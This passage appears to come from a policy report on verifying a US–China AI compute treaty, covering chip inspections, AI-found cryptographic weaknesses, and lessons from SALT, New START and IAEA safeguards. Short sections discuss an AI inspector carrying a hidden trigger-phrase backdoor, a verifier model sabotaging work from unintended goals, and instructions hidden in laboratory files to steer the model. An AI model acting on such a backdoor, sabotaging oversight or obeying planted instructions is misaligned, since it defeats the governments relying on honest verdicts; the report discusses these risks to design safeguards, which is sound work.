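A FlexHEG fitted later falls between the built-in features and the attached devices. If the two governments built the secure processor together, neither would have to trust the maker of the AI chip very much. They would still depend on the maker for a connection that let the secure processor see the real contents of the chip's memory, whereas a network tap needs no such connection.

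CSET's finding that timed replies cost less than visits may not hold under a treaty. Its simulations concern exported chips, which can end up with many buyers in many countries, whereas treaty inspectors would start with a few enormous sites. One visit to a data centre with 100,000 chips would cover about as many chips as Nvidia's location tool does now.

The visitors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a host has secretly removed 1% of the 100,000 chips it declared and left their slots empty. If inspectors check 300 slots at random, the chance that they find at least one empty is:

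1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Inspectors would need to arrive at short notice and compare serial numbers or physical fingerprints so that the host could not fill the slots with broken chips. Cameras could monitor the exits between visits. These checks would work for wafers and hard-wired chips without a new formula, as long as the declaration listed them.

Inspectors visiting a site can't see what a chip did last month, and a host that admits them may still refuse them access to its programs. To find out what the chips ran, governments would need taps, replay or a secure processor. So the most useful thing to build first may be a small security processor that both sides have examined, with a standard connection that American and Chinese manufacturers could add to their designs. The same processor could then be used even when the chips change. Its signatures would be trustworthy only as long as nobody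 could forge them.

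## The December 2026 cryptography findings and verification against stronger AI

In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses have always existed, because they come from the underlying mathematics rather than a programming mistake. They matter for verification because inspectors would rely on cryptography to tell a genuine report from a forged one.

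The companies have not named any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot judge which equipment an attack could affect or how much computation it would take. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards. These newer standards from the US agency NIST are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

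Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but told operators to find out where they use older algorithms and to deal with equipment that nobody can patch. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

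AI has also found weaknesses in newer designs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. In November, the company shared results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. These results are unrelated to the December findings. Outside cryptographers explain in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack is nowhere near breaking those standards. Even against the smallest versions, it would take far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, a number with over 300 digits. But they expect the attack to improve, and the mathematics now looks less safe in the long run.

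### What a forger could do

Inspectors check a chip's signature with a public key that matches the chip's secret one. A thief who extracts the secret key from one chip can imitate only that chip. A mathematical shortcut for forging signatures would be worse, because a forger could imitate every chip that used the same signature scheme without touching any of them.

Nobody has reported that the December weaknesses affect any verification tool. The table shows what could happen if the cryptography behind each one failed.

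| Tool | What the cryptography does | What a cheat or spy could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Shows which chip signed a report | Forge reports from any chip with that scheme |
| Sealed logs | Fix the records before inspectors pick a sample | Replace a record with a harmless one |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Show that a claim is true without revealing secrets | "Prove" a false claim |
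| Encrypted records | Hide trade secrets and customers' data | Read copies made years earlier |

Forgery mostly threatens future evidence. If inspectors copied a log before anyone could forge its signatures, they can still rely on it. Breaking encryption also exposes older records, because a rival could store encrypted training records in 2027 and decrypt them in 2035. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

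Inspectors can still count chips, remove network cables and question staff whatever happens to the mathematics.

### Replacing a signature scheme

A software maker can replace a signature scheme by sending out an update. A secure chip is harder to change because it needs a fixed starting point for deciding which software to trust. Designers often build the first checking program and the maker's public key permanently into the chip so that an intruder can't alter them. If the signature scheme behind that first check fails, an update can't reliably repair it, because a forger could sign updates too.

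Signature size is another obstacle. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new NIST standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older scheme. A small security processor may not have enough memory for ML-DSA, or its circuits may speed up only the older scheme.

Suppose every new AI chip from today on carries the same fixed signature scheme, and the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If somebody broke the scheme after three years, about 94% of all computing power would be in chips whose signatures prove nothing. Even if manufacturers switched to a sound scheme immediately, the affected chips would make up more than a tenth of the world's computing power for over two years. Putting a simple mechanism into chips early is therefore much less attractive if nobody can replace its cryptography.

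CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. A chip could sign each report under two schemes, and inspectors would accept the report only if both signatures were valid. If each scheme had a 10% chance of failing during a treaty's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The real chance may be higher, because the same AI model could attack both.

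Replaceable cryptography also raises a political problem. As with a FlexHEG's software, both governments would probably have to approve each change, and a government that had secretly found a weakness would have good reason to refuse the repair. The governments could avoid this by examining a spare scheme in advance, building it into every processor, and letting either side switch to it without the other's approval. IFP recommends hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could rehearse such a switch before a treaty depended on it.

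A switch across two countries would still be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which control their own systems, are giving themselves until mid-2027. The US government has given its agencies until 2030, which Otto notes is five years earlier than the previous deadline.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thinks the timing is good. The world is already changing its algorithms, so AI attacks can show which new ones deserve confidence before everyone depends on them. Designers of verification tools are in an even better position because they have installed almost nothing yet.

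### Four threats from more capable AI

Scher and Thiergart anticipated this kind of problem in 2024. They argue that researchers are designing many verification tools for a world without very capable AI, and these tools will probably fail once AI systems match human experts at many tasks. Their argument combines several threats that differ in likelihood and need different remedies.

The most immediate threat is spying. Scher and Thiergart cite a study of data-centre security that describes the most dangerous operations as roughly the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few states can do this today. With expert-level AI, many more could, and a major power's top operation might use 100,000 AI workers. Success would not grow in proportion to staff, because somebody would still have to bribe a guard or open a sealed enclosure by hand. Software attacks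 don't need such help, though, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside companies by July 2026. Plan A's restrictions would not prevent these attacks, because a data centre limited to approved models could run thousands of copies of one as hackers without training anything.

Scher and Thiergart warned that even highly trusted cryptographic methods, including post-quantum ones, might be broken. That was speculative in 2024 and is less so now, but the recent findings support the narrower claim that AI can find flaws in particular schemes. Anthropic found no better attack on a less efficient family of lattice schemes with less mathematical structure to exploit, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure.

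A superintelligent system might also invent a new way to make advanced chips. Inspectors who tracked chips from known factories would miss these, and better cryptography would not help. There is no sign of this yet, and a new kind of factory would still need equipment, electricity and staff, which intelligence agencies might notice. Inventing such a method would also take far more capable AI than spying does, so an agreement that kept AI below that level would postpone the threat. But the tools that enforce this limit also depend on it to remain adequate, so one successful secret project could defeat both.

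The verifiers' own AI could be unreliable too. Inspectors might use a model to guard their records or look for cheating, and the model might sabotage the work if it had goals its developers never intended. Using more AI to defend against spies and codebreakers would increase this risk.

Scher and Thiergart imagine decades of technical progress within months. If ten years of progress took six months, a mechanism that took two years to replace would face 40 years' worth of new attacks. In 1986, 40 years before the December 2026 findings, the US government's standard cipher was DES. By 1998, a machine that cost less than $250,000 could break it in under three days.

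Scher and Thiergart conclude that designing tools now to withstand superintelligence is "likely futile". This is sensible, but it doesn't rule out tools for an agreement in the next few years, while AI is near the level of human experts. For those tools, it is a reason to prefer parts that engineers can replace over a chip mechanism that takes years to perfect and then cannot change.

### An AI inspector that forgets what it read

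AI can also help the verifiers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated claims without revealing the secrets behind them. The process might go like this:

1. Both governments approve an AI model and the exact question it will answer, such as whether any project in a laboratory broke the limits.
2. Technicians load the model onto an isolated computer in the host country, along with the laboratory's code, data and logs.
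3. The model reads everything and reports only "yes" or "no".
4. The technicians erase the computer's memory.

Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector could forget a rival's training code after reading it, and it could also examine far more records. This would help most with research audits, where the inspector has to understand an experiment to know what it was for.

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information, so one verdict a week for ten years would reveal at most about 65 bytes, roughly the length of one short sentence. But with 20 well-chosen questions, a government could distinguish among a million possibilities, enough to closely estimate a secret model's size. The host would therefore need to approve the questions as well as the model.

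It is much harder to agree on who trains the inspector. If American developers did it, they could teach it to report a violation whenever Washington wanted one, or to ignore a violation when it saw a certain phrase. Chinese experts could study the model for months without finding this hidden behaviour, because nobody can yet reliably work out how a model will behave from its weights. American experts would have the same problem with a Chinese model. The two governments could train one together, but each would have to check all the training data and trust the chips that processed it. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted.

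The verifying government and the host may not need a single inspector that everyone trusts. The verifying government mainly needs an honest verdict, so it could supply the inspecting model. The host mainly needs to protect its secrets, so it could limit what left the computer and supervise the erasure. Both would still have to trust the computer, because a host that controlled it could change the verdict or copy the model. With a copy, the host could privately test thousands of disguised projects until one passed. It could also hide instructions to the model in the laboratory's files.

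One safeguard would be to use several inspector models from different developers on separate computers, much as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recomputing samples on several different trusted machines. Similar training could still give the inspector models similar blind spots.

False alarms would also be a problem. If the inspector wrongly flagged one honest project in 1,000, it would produce about ten false accusations for every 10,000 honest projects it reviewed. A bare "yes" gives the host nothing to rebut, so people would have to look at the flagged projects and learn some of the secrets the system was supposed to protect. An AI inspector therefore seems more useful for deciding where human inspectors should look than for giving a final verdict. It also could not detect a project missing from the records.

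AI can help in ways that require less trust. A model could write a proof that a security processor's software follows its specification, and both governments could check the proof with their own simple programs. They would not need to know who trained the model or what its goals were. They would still have to make sure the specification was right and the hardware matched it.

### Better analysis and the leakage of secrets

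Even if an inspector were perfectly honest, a rival might still learn other things from the data. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that better analysis makes cheating easier to detect and secrets easier to infer from the same data. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and send limited reports on their chip use to a technical secretariat they run jointly. A series of reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. They could also keep the reports and study them again with better AI a few years later.

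Daley describes a resulting loop in which a government that fears such analysis restricts the data it shares, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which revives the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The argument is strongest against methods that send detailed records across a border. It is weaker against a traffic cap, which limits what a rack can do but doesn't reveal its work, or a camera that only counts chips. But those methods leave more questions unanswered, and Daley expects opponents to treat each one as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

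Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. Designers would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The AI inspector is an extreme version of this idea. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state, and that it could not control what intelligence agencies inferred from other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which cover far less than a whole treaty would.

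Daley wants governments and outside experts to test candidate tools in short cycles before negotiating positions harden. The tests would measure what the tools detect, how quickly they give warning, and what they leak. For example, a trial of a network tap could measure the smallest training run it catches. Analysts with the best available AI could then use the same recordings to see how much of the laboratory's work they can reconstruct.

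## Missile treaties that counted launchers: SALT I to New START

Nobody has yet tried an AI verification tool under a real agreement, but the United States and Russia spent half a century checking limits on each other's nuclear missiles. Their first such agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads, although the number of warheads determines how many targets a country can destroy. The launcher count was therefore a proxy, like a FLOP threshold, and new technology undermined it within a few years.

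### What satellites could see

The 1972 Interim Agreement, or SALT I, was meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. It covered launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based on land, and for missiles on submarines. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings:

| Limit on | United States | Soviet Union |
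|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Under SALT I, neither government had to admit inspectors. According to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The treaty therefore relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide anything from it.

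Launchers suited this method. A silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, and a missile submarine needs a large shipyard, so satellites could photograph both. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show the missile inside. The agreement also let each side modernise its missiles, so either could put a better one in an old silo.

### Three warheads on one missile

The better missiles carried MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads in flight, each aimed at a different target.

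Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers, each holding a missile with one warhead. Over several years it replaces these with missiles that carry three. It now has 3,000 warheads and still has 1,000 launchers, so it has violated nothing. Its rival's satellites count 1,000 silos and confirm full compliance. With L launchers and an average of m warheads on each missile, the number of warheads is:

W = L × m

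SALT I capped L and left m free, much as a FLOP threshold caps operations and leaves algorithmic efficiency free.

MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. With three warheads per missile, an attacker with 1,000 missiles could aim a warhead at each of 1,000 silos using only 334 missiles, and keep 666 in reserve.

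Events in the 1970s were close to the example. The table gives the combined total of land-based and submarine missiles at the end of each year, based on estimates by Norris, Arkin and Cochran in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*.

| Year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
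| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 2,388 | 2,909 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |

The United States had the same number of launchers in 1976 as in 1969, but four times as many warheads on them. The Soviet Union more than doubled its warheads between 1976 and 1980 without adding a launcher.

The Soviet figures are less certain because Norris and colleagues had to assume how many warheads each type of missile carried. Governments had the same problem. The US Defense Department put the Soviet total, including bombs on aircraft, at 7,000 on 1 January 1981. Two weeks earlier, Britain's defence secretary had told Parliament it was about 8,500 (Hansard 1980). Britain assumed that every missile carried the largest load known for its type, which may explain much of the difference.

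### A gap that negotiators knew about

American officials had discussed MIRVs for years before they signed SALT I. President Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965. That April, the Defense Intelligence Agency (1965) did not expect the Soviet Union to have MIRVs before 1970. The first American flight test followed in August 1968.

A month before that test, US intelligence analysts had set out the verification problem, according to Kieninger's archival study *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). Other countries could detect flight tests of MIRVs, but could not tell MIRVed missiles from ordinary ones once they were deployed. A ban on testing would therefore work only if both sides accepted it before either had finished its tests.

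Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, argued in 1969 that both sides should stop where they were. He warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. According to a memo to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads. Norris and colleagues estimate that the whole Soviet land-based force carried 3,218 at the end of 1978. The warning was about right, though the close match is partly luck because the warheads were spread over several types of missile.

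Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep MIRVs because the United States was ahead. Under pressure from Congress, they proposed a ban on testing and deployment in April 1970, but demanded on-site inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections. The United States finished its tests by that summer, and a ban on testing after that would have kept the Soviet Union behind. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and first deployed them in 1974.

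Kieninger blames the White House, and there is strong evidence that it designed its offer to fail. Kissinger's scientific advisers thought intelligence agencies could monitor a ban without inspections. But a sincere offer might still have failed. The Soviet Union was behind and had its own reasons to keep testing, and Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether it would have agreed to Smith's plan. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

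Negotiators deliberately left warheads uncapped in SALT I, and the United States, which benefited at first, soon regretted it. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that America would keep its lead in warheads. Nine months later he told a colleague that without limits on Soviet MIRVs the United States would face "an unbelievable strategic problem". A government with better training algorithms than its rival would have a similar motive to accept a cap on computing and leave algorithmic efficiency out of the treaty.

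### Counting by type

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in outline that each could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, including at most 1,320 launchers for missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). They then had to specify which launchers counted toward the lower limit. A *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) had a separate protocol on verifying MIRVs.

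SALT II, signed in 1979, solved the problem by counting launchers by type. Under an agreed statement in the treaty, if one launcher had been developed and tested for missiles with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher. Each side could observe the other's tests with satellites and radars, so neither had to look inside a silo. The rule led to some overcounting, because a launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher even if its missile carried a single warhead.

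The type rule made clever use of existing tools, but it arrived late. Both sides already had thousands of MIRV warheads, and the treaty limited them only moderately, as Podvig (2008) notes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The US Senate never approved SALT II, although both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains that each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that each held a missile, and multiplied by the assigned number. Each side's total could not exceed 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. By this time the two governments were exchanging detailed data on their weapons' locations and capabilities, and inspectors visited bases to check it.

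### Counting the warheads themselves

Under New START, signed in 2010, the two sides counted the warheads actually on their missiles. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

Satellites could not verify that count, so inspectors had to inspect missiles in person. When they arrived at a base, the host declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one to check. The host opened that missile's nose section with the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing the warheads' design.

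Each side could make up to ten such inspections a year. If a tenth of the host's missiles carried undeclared warheads and the inspectors chose at random, the chance of finding at least one such missile in a year would be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Over two years, the risk of discovery would be 88%. In a force of 400 missiles, that violation would involve 40. If each had two extra warheads, the host would gain 80 warheads, about 5% of its limit. This was a small gain for such a high risk of discovery.

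The four counting rules give different results for the same force. The table assumes 1,000 missiles of a type tested with three warheads.

| Treaty | What the parties counted | If each missile carries one | If each missile carries three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Launchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SALT II | Launchers of types tested with MIRVs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| START I | Launchers times the number assigned to the type | 3,000 | 3,000 |
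| New START | Warheads on the missiles | 1,000 | 3,000 |

New START's warhead count was the most accurate on the day of an inspection, but START I's better showed what a country could have after a few months of adding warheads from storage. AI verification involves the same choice. MIRI's draft treaty rates a cluster by what its chips could do, whereas replay and log audits measure what they did. A limit on use lets the host keep more hardware but gives its rival less protection if the agreement ends.

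Even New START kept one crude proxy, counting each bomber as one warhead. Norris and colleagues had estimated in the 1980s that an American bomber on alert carried about 22 weapons. Both governments tolerated the undercount because bombers are slow and visible.

### New kinds of weapon

New START covered ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Its negotiators expected that someone would invent another kind of strategic weapon, so Article V allowed a party that believed one was emerging to raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body of American and Russian officials (treaty reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

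The commission could agree on technical changes to the treaty's protocol alone, but changing either side's obligations required a formal amendment. Article V gave a government only the right to raise a question. It set no deadline for an answer, named no arbiter, and did not require the other side to hold back the weapon during discussions.

Several new weapons that President Putin presented in March 2018 tested the arrangement. One was Avangard, a glide vehicle that a missile carries to high altitude and releases. It then steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound instead of falling along a predictable arc. Russia mounted it on the RS-18, an ICBM that the treaty already listed by name, and accepted that it counted under the treaty. Russia exhibited Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, as the treaty required for new types, and reportedly began deploying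 it the next month. The old definitions still worked because Avangard used an existing missile and silo.

Poseidon and Burevestnik were harder to classify under New START. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range. Each is supposed to deliver a nuclear warhead to another continent, as an ICBM does. But neither is a bomber, and neither is a ballistic missile, since Poseidon travels underwater and Burevestnik flies like an aircraft. Russian officials said that some of their new systems fell outside the treaty's definitions, and on a literal reading they had a good case.

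In March 2019, Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said his government was not interested in widening New START to include the new systems. He said that in a new treaty, Russia would also want to discuss American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. By May, the United States had begun expert talks with Russia about the new systems. The clause could lead to talks, but Russia had no reason to give up an advantage without getting something in return.

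Neither weapon appears to have been in regular service when the treaty ended, so the dispute never made the 1,550 limit meaningless the way MIRVs had made the launcher limit meaningless. But it shows that an AI treaty would need a stronger clause for new chips. A new kind of chip would count provisionally from the day it left the factory, perhaps by its peak operations, until both sides agreed on a better measure. The government with the new hardware would then want a quick decision, but it would also be the most likely to reject such a clause during negotiations.

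### How New START ended

Russia and the United States extended New START in 2021 for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the United States could no longer check Russia's warhead count on site. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

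In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the expiry left no legally binding limits on US and Russian strategic weapons. Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal and said he wanted a new treaty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026).

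Nothing has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, there was still no new agreement or dialogue, according to the Russian news report *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi announced in Shenzhen that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

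SALT I and New START therefore failed in different ways. SALT I's launcher limit became obsolete while both governments were observing it. New START's inspectors could still count warheads accurately, but the governments stopped letting them in. Technology contributed to the second failure, since American officials complained in 2019 that the treaty didn't cover Russia's new weapons. But they also complained that it left out China, which no counting rule could have fixed. The war and the unanswered offer seem to explain more than technology does.

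START II, signed in 1993, was the most thorough answer to MIRVs. It would have banned them on land-based missiles, much as Smith had wanted in 1969. It never took effect, because Russia's parliament made it conditional on American approval of agreements about missile defence, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*.

New START counted only the warheads loaded on missiles, which made its count accurate but let each side leave places on its missiles empty and store the spare warheads. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, says the United States let the treaty lapse because it wanted to use this reserve. That is Russia's account of the motive, but the reserve exists. A country with 400 missiles that each carry one warhead and have room for three could add 800 warheads, more than half the old limit, without building any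 missiles.

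## Nuclear safeguards after Iraq, and the chemical weapons schedules

New START's inspectors visited bases that the other side had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also checked what governments declared, and until 1991 it checked little else. That year inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent a decade secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a site the IAEA regularly visited. Governments responded by giving the agency new rights of access. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a different gap, which was exposed in 2018 when an attacker in England used a nerve agent missing from the treaty's lists. The treaty already banned the attack, so its members only had to change the lists.

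### Bookkeeping for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, contains the standard terms. The method is a kind of bookkeeping:

1. The government divides its nuclear plants into areas and records all material that enters or leaves each one.
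2. It reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days.
3. From time to time, plant staff measure everything that is there.
4. Inspectors compare the records with the measurements, take some of their own, and work out how much material is unaccounted for.

For each area:

unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of enriched uranium, receives 400 kg and sends out 390 kg. It should have 1,010 kg left, but staff find 1,006 kg. If their measurements are accurate to within 0.5%, or about 5 kg, the missing 4 kg may be measurement error. At a plant ten times larger, a 0.5% margin would be about 50 kg, enough for about three bombs if the uranium was highly enriched. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. An audit of chip-hours has the same weakness, since a 1% error at a data centre with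 100,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000.

The agreement legally applied to almost all the nuclear material in a country, declared or not. But on routine visits, inspectors could enter only agreed points in declared plants, usually with one to seven days' notice. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but by 1992 it had never held one. It had to consult the government first, and any dispute went to the agency's board.

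### An old method that experts had dismissed

Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the programme cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 27,000 people. They report that engineers at Tuwaitha, the main research site, built several generations of enrichment machines while the IAEA was inspecting two reactors there.

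Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Iraq tried several ways of concentrating it, including centrifuges, but relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and bends the beam with a magnet. Lighter atoms turn more sharply, because the radius of an atom's path (r) depends on its mass (m):

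r ∝ √m

Iraq's larger machines bent the uranium's path to a radius of about one metre. The radius for uranium-235 is about 6 mm smaller than for the heavier uranium-238, which is enough to collect them separately.

The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, but experts thought it too inefficient for a modern programme. Gsponer (2001) was an exception, and recalls in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq planned to use it. Davis and Kay call the general failure to see this a major intelligence error. Experts had not considered how far modern electronics could improve a 1940s design. Iraq also had cheap hydroelectric power, and it could buy the parts freely because export controls did not cover them. It ordered the magnets' iron cores from Europe in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home.

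The plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had eight separators running when the war began, out of a planned 70. At full capacity it could have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay don't know whether Iraq could have reached that output. Iraq said the plant had produced only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%.

A government that wants to cheat may accept an inefficient method if nobody is watching for it. In AI, that could mean spreading a training run over many ordinary sites, or using chips that the leading companies have abandoned. Inspectors who looked only for the methods those companies use would repeat the mistake.

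### How inspectors found the programme

Intelligence and inspectors' access exposed Iraq's programme. During the war, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission bombed the largest building at Tarmiya, and analysts then saw hundreds of people removing equipment. A defector later described a huge electromagnetic project. Meanwhile, the UN Security Council had required Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere as a condition of the ceasefire.

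On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound in Al Fallujah. Guards kept them out but let some climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy, which was carrying parts of the separators. Iraq then admitted the enrichment programme but denied it wanted a bomb, until inspectors found its weapon design records in Baghdad that September.

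None of this required a new instrument, but it depended on Iraq's defeat and pressure from the Security Council. Even then, Iraqi security staff fired on inspectors and detained a team for four days. The United States and China would not give each other's inspectors such powers in an AI treaty.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA concluded that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. It could do some of this under existing agreements, but the rest needed new legal authority. In May 1997, almost six years after the truck chase, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that each country can add to its agreement. The main changes were:

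| | 1972 agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What governments report | Nuclear material and the plants that use it | Also uranium mines, factories making key equipment, some research without nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors can go | On routine visits, agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings on those sites, and any location the IAEA names for taking samples |
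| Usual notice | One day to one week | 24 hours, or two hours for some visits to declared sites |

The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice periods. If a government cannot admit inspectors to a place they name, it must make every reasonable effort to meet their requirements nearby or by other means. It can also arrange visits in a way that protects trade secrets, and AI companies would want the same protection.

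Samples are valuable because they can reveal secret uranium enrichment whatever method was used. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for tiny particles of enriched uranium, which both magnetic separation and centrifuges can leave behind. AI training has no equivalent, because a model's weights are a file and leave no physical traces in a data centre.

The protocol also has a list of equipment whose manufacture governments must report, which now includes electromagnetic separators. The IAEA's board can amend the list on expert advice, and changes take effect four months later. This is a good model for a list of AI chips, because adding a chip would not require renegotiating the treaty.

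Countries can still refuse the protocol itself. According to the IAEA (2025), 191 countries had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them had the protocol as well. Several of the countries that cause most concern are, or have been, outside it:

- **Iran** applied the protocol from 2016 to 2021 under a nuclear deal, as Murphy (2026) notes in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*. In November 2026 it refused to let inspectors into its damaged nuclear sites until the war in the region ends, according to Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* (2026).
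- **North Korea** announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and has admitted no inspectors since 2009.
- **Syria** secretly built most of a reactor under Bashar al-Assad. The IAEA closed its investigation only in September 2026, after a new government had let inspectors visit two sites, according to Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (2026).
- **Saudi Arabia** has a planned nuclear deal with the United States that would let it enrich uranium without adopting the protocol.

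The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the deal would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that the IAEA's chief called the terms "very satisfactory". But such inspections would not have helped at Tarmiya, which Iraq had not declared.

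An AI treaty that began with declared data centres and left wider access for later would risk the same result, because the governments with the most to hide could decline the addition. Negotiators are more likely to win the right to visit undeclared sites if they seek it at the start, when each side still wants something from the other.

The right to enter any building would also stay useful longer than most equipment, because inspectors could bring whatever instruments suit the technology of the day. But a government can withdraw access, as Iran did in 2021, much faster than its rival can replace it.

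### A broad ban with narrow lists

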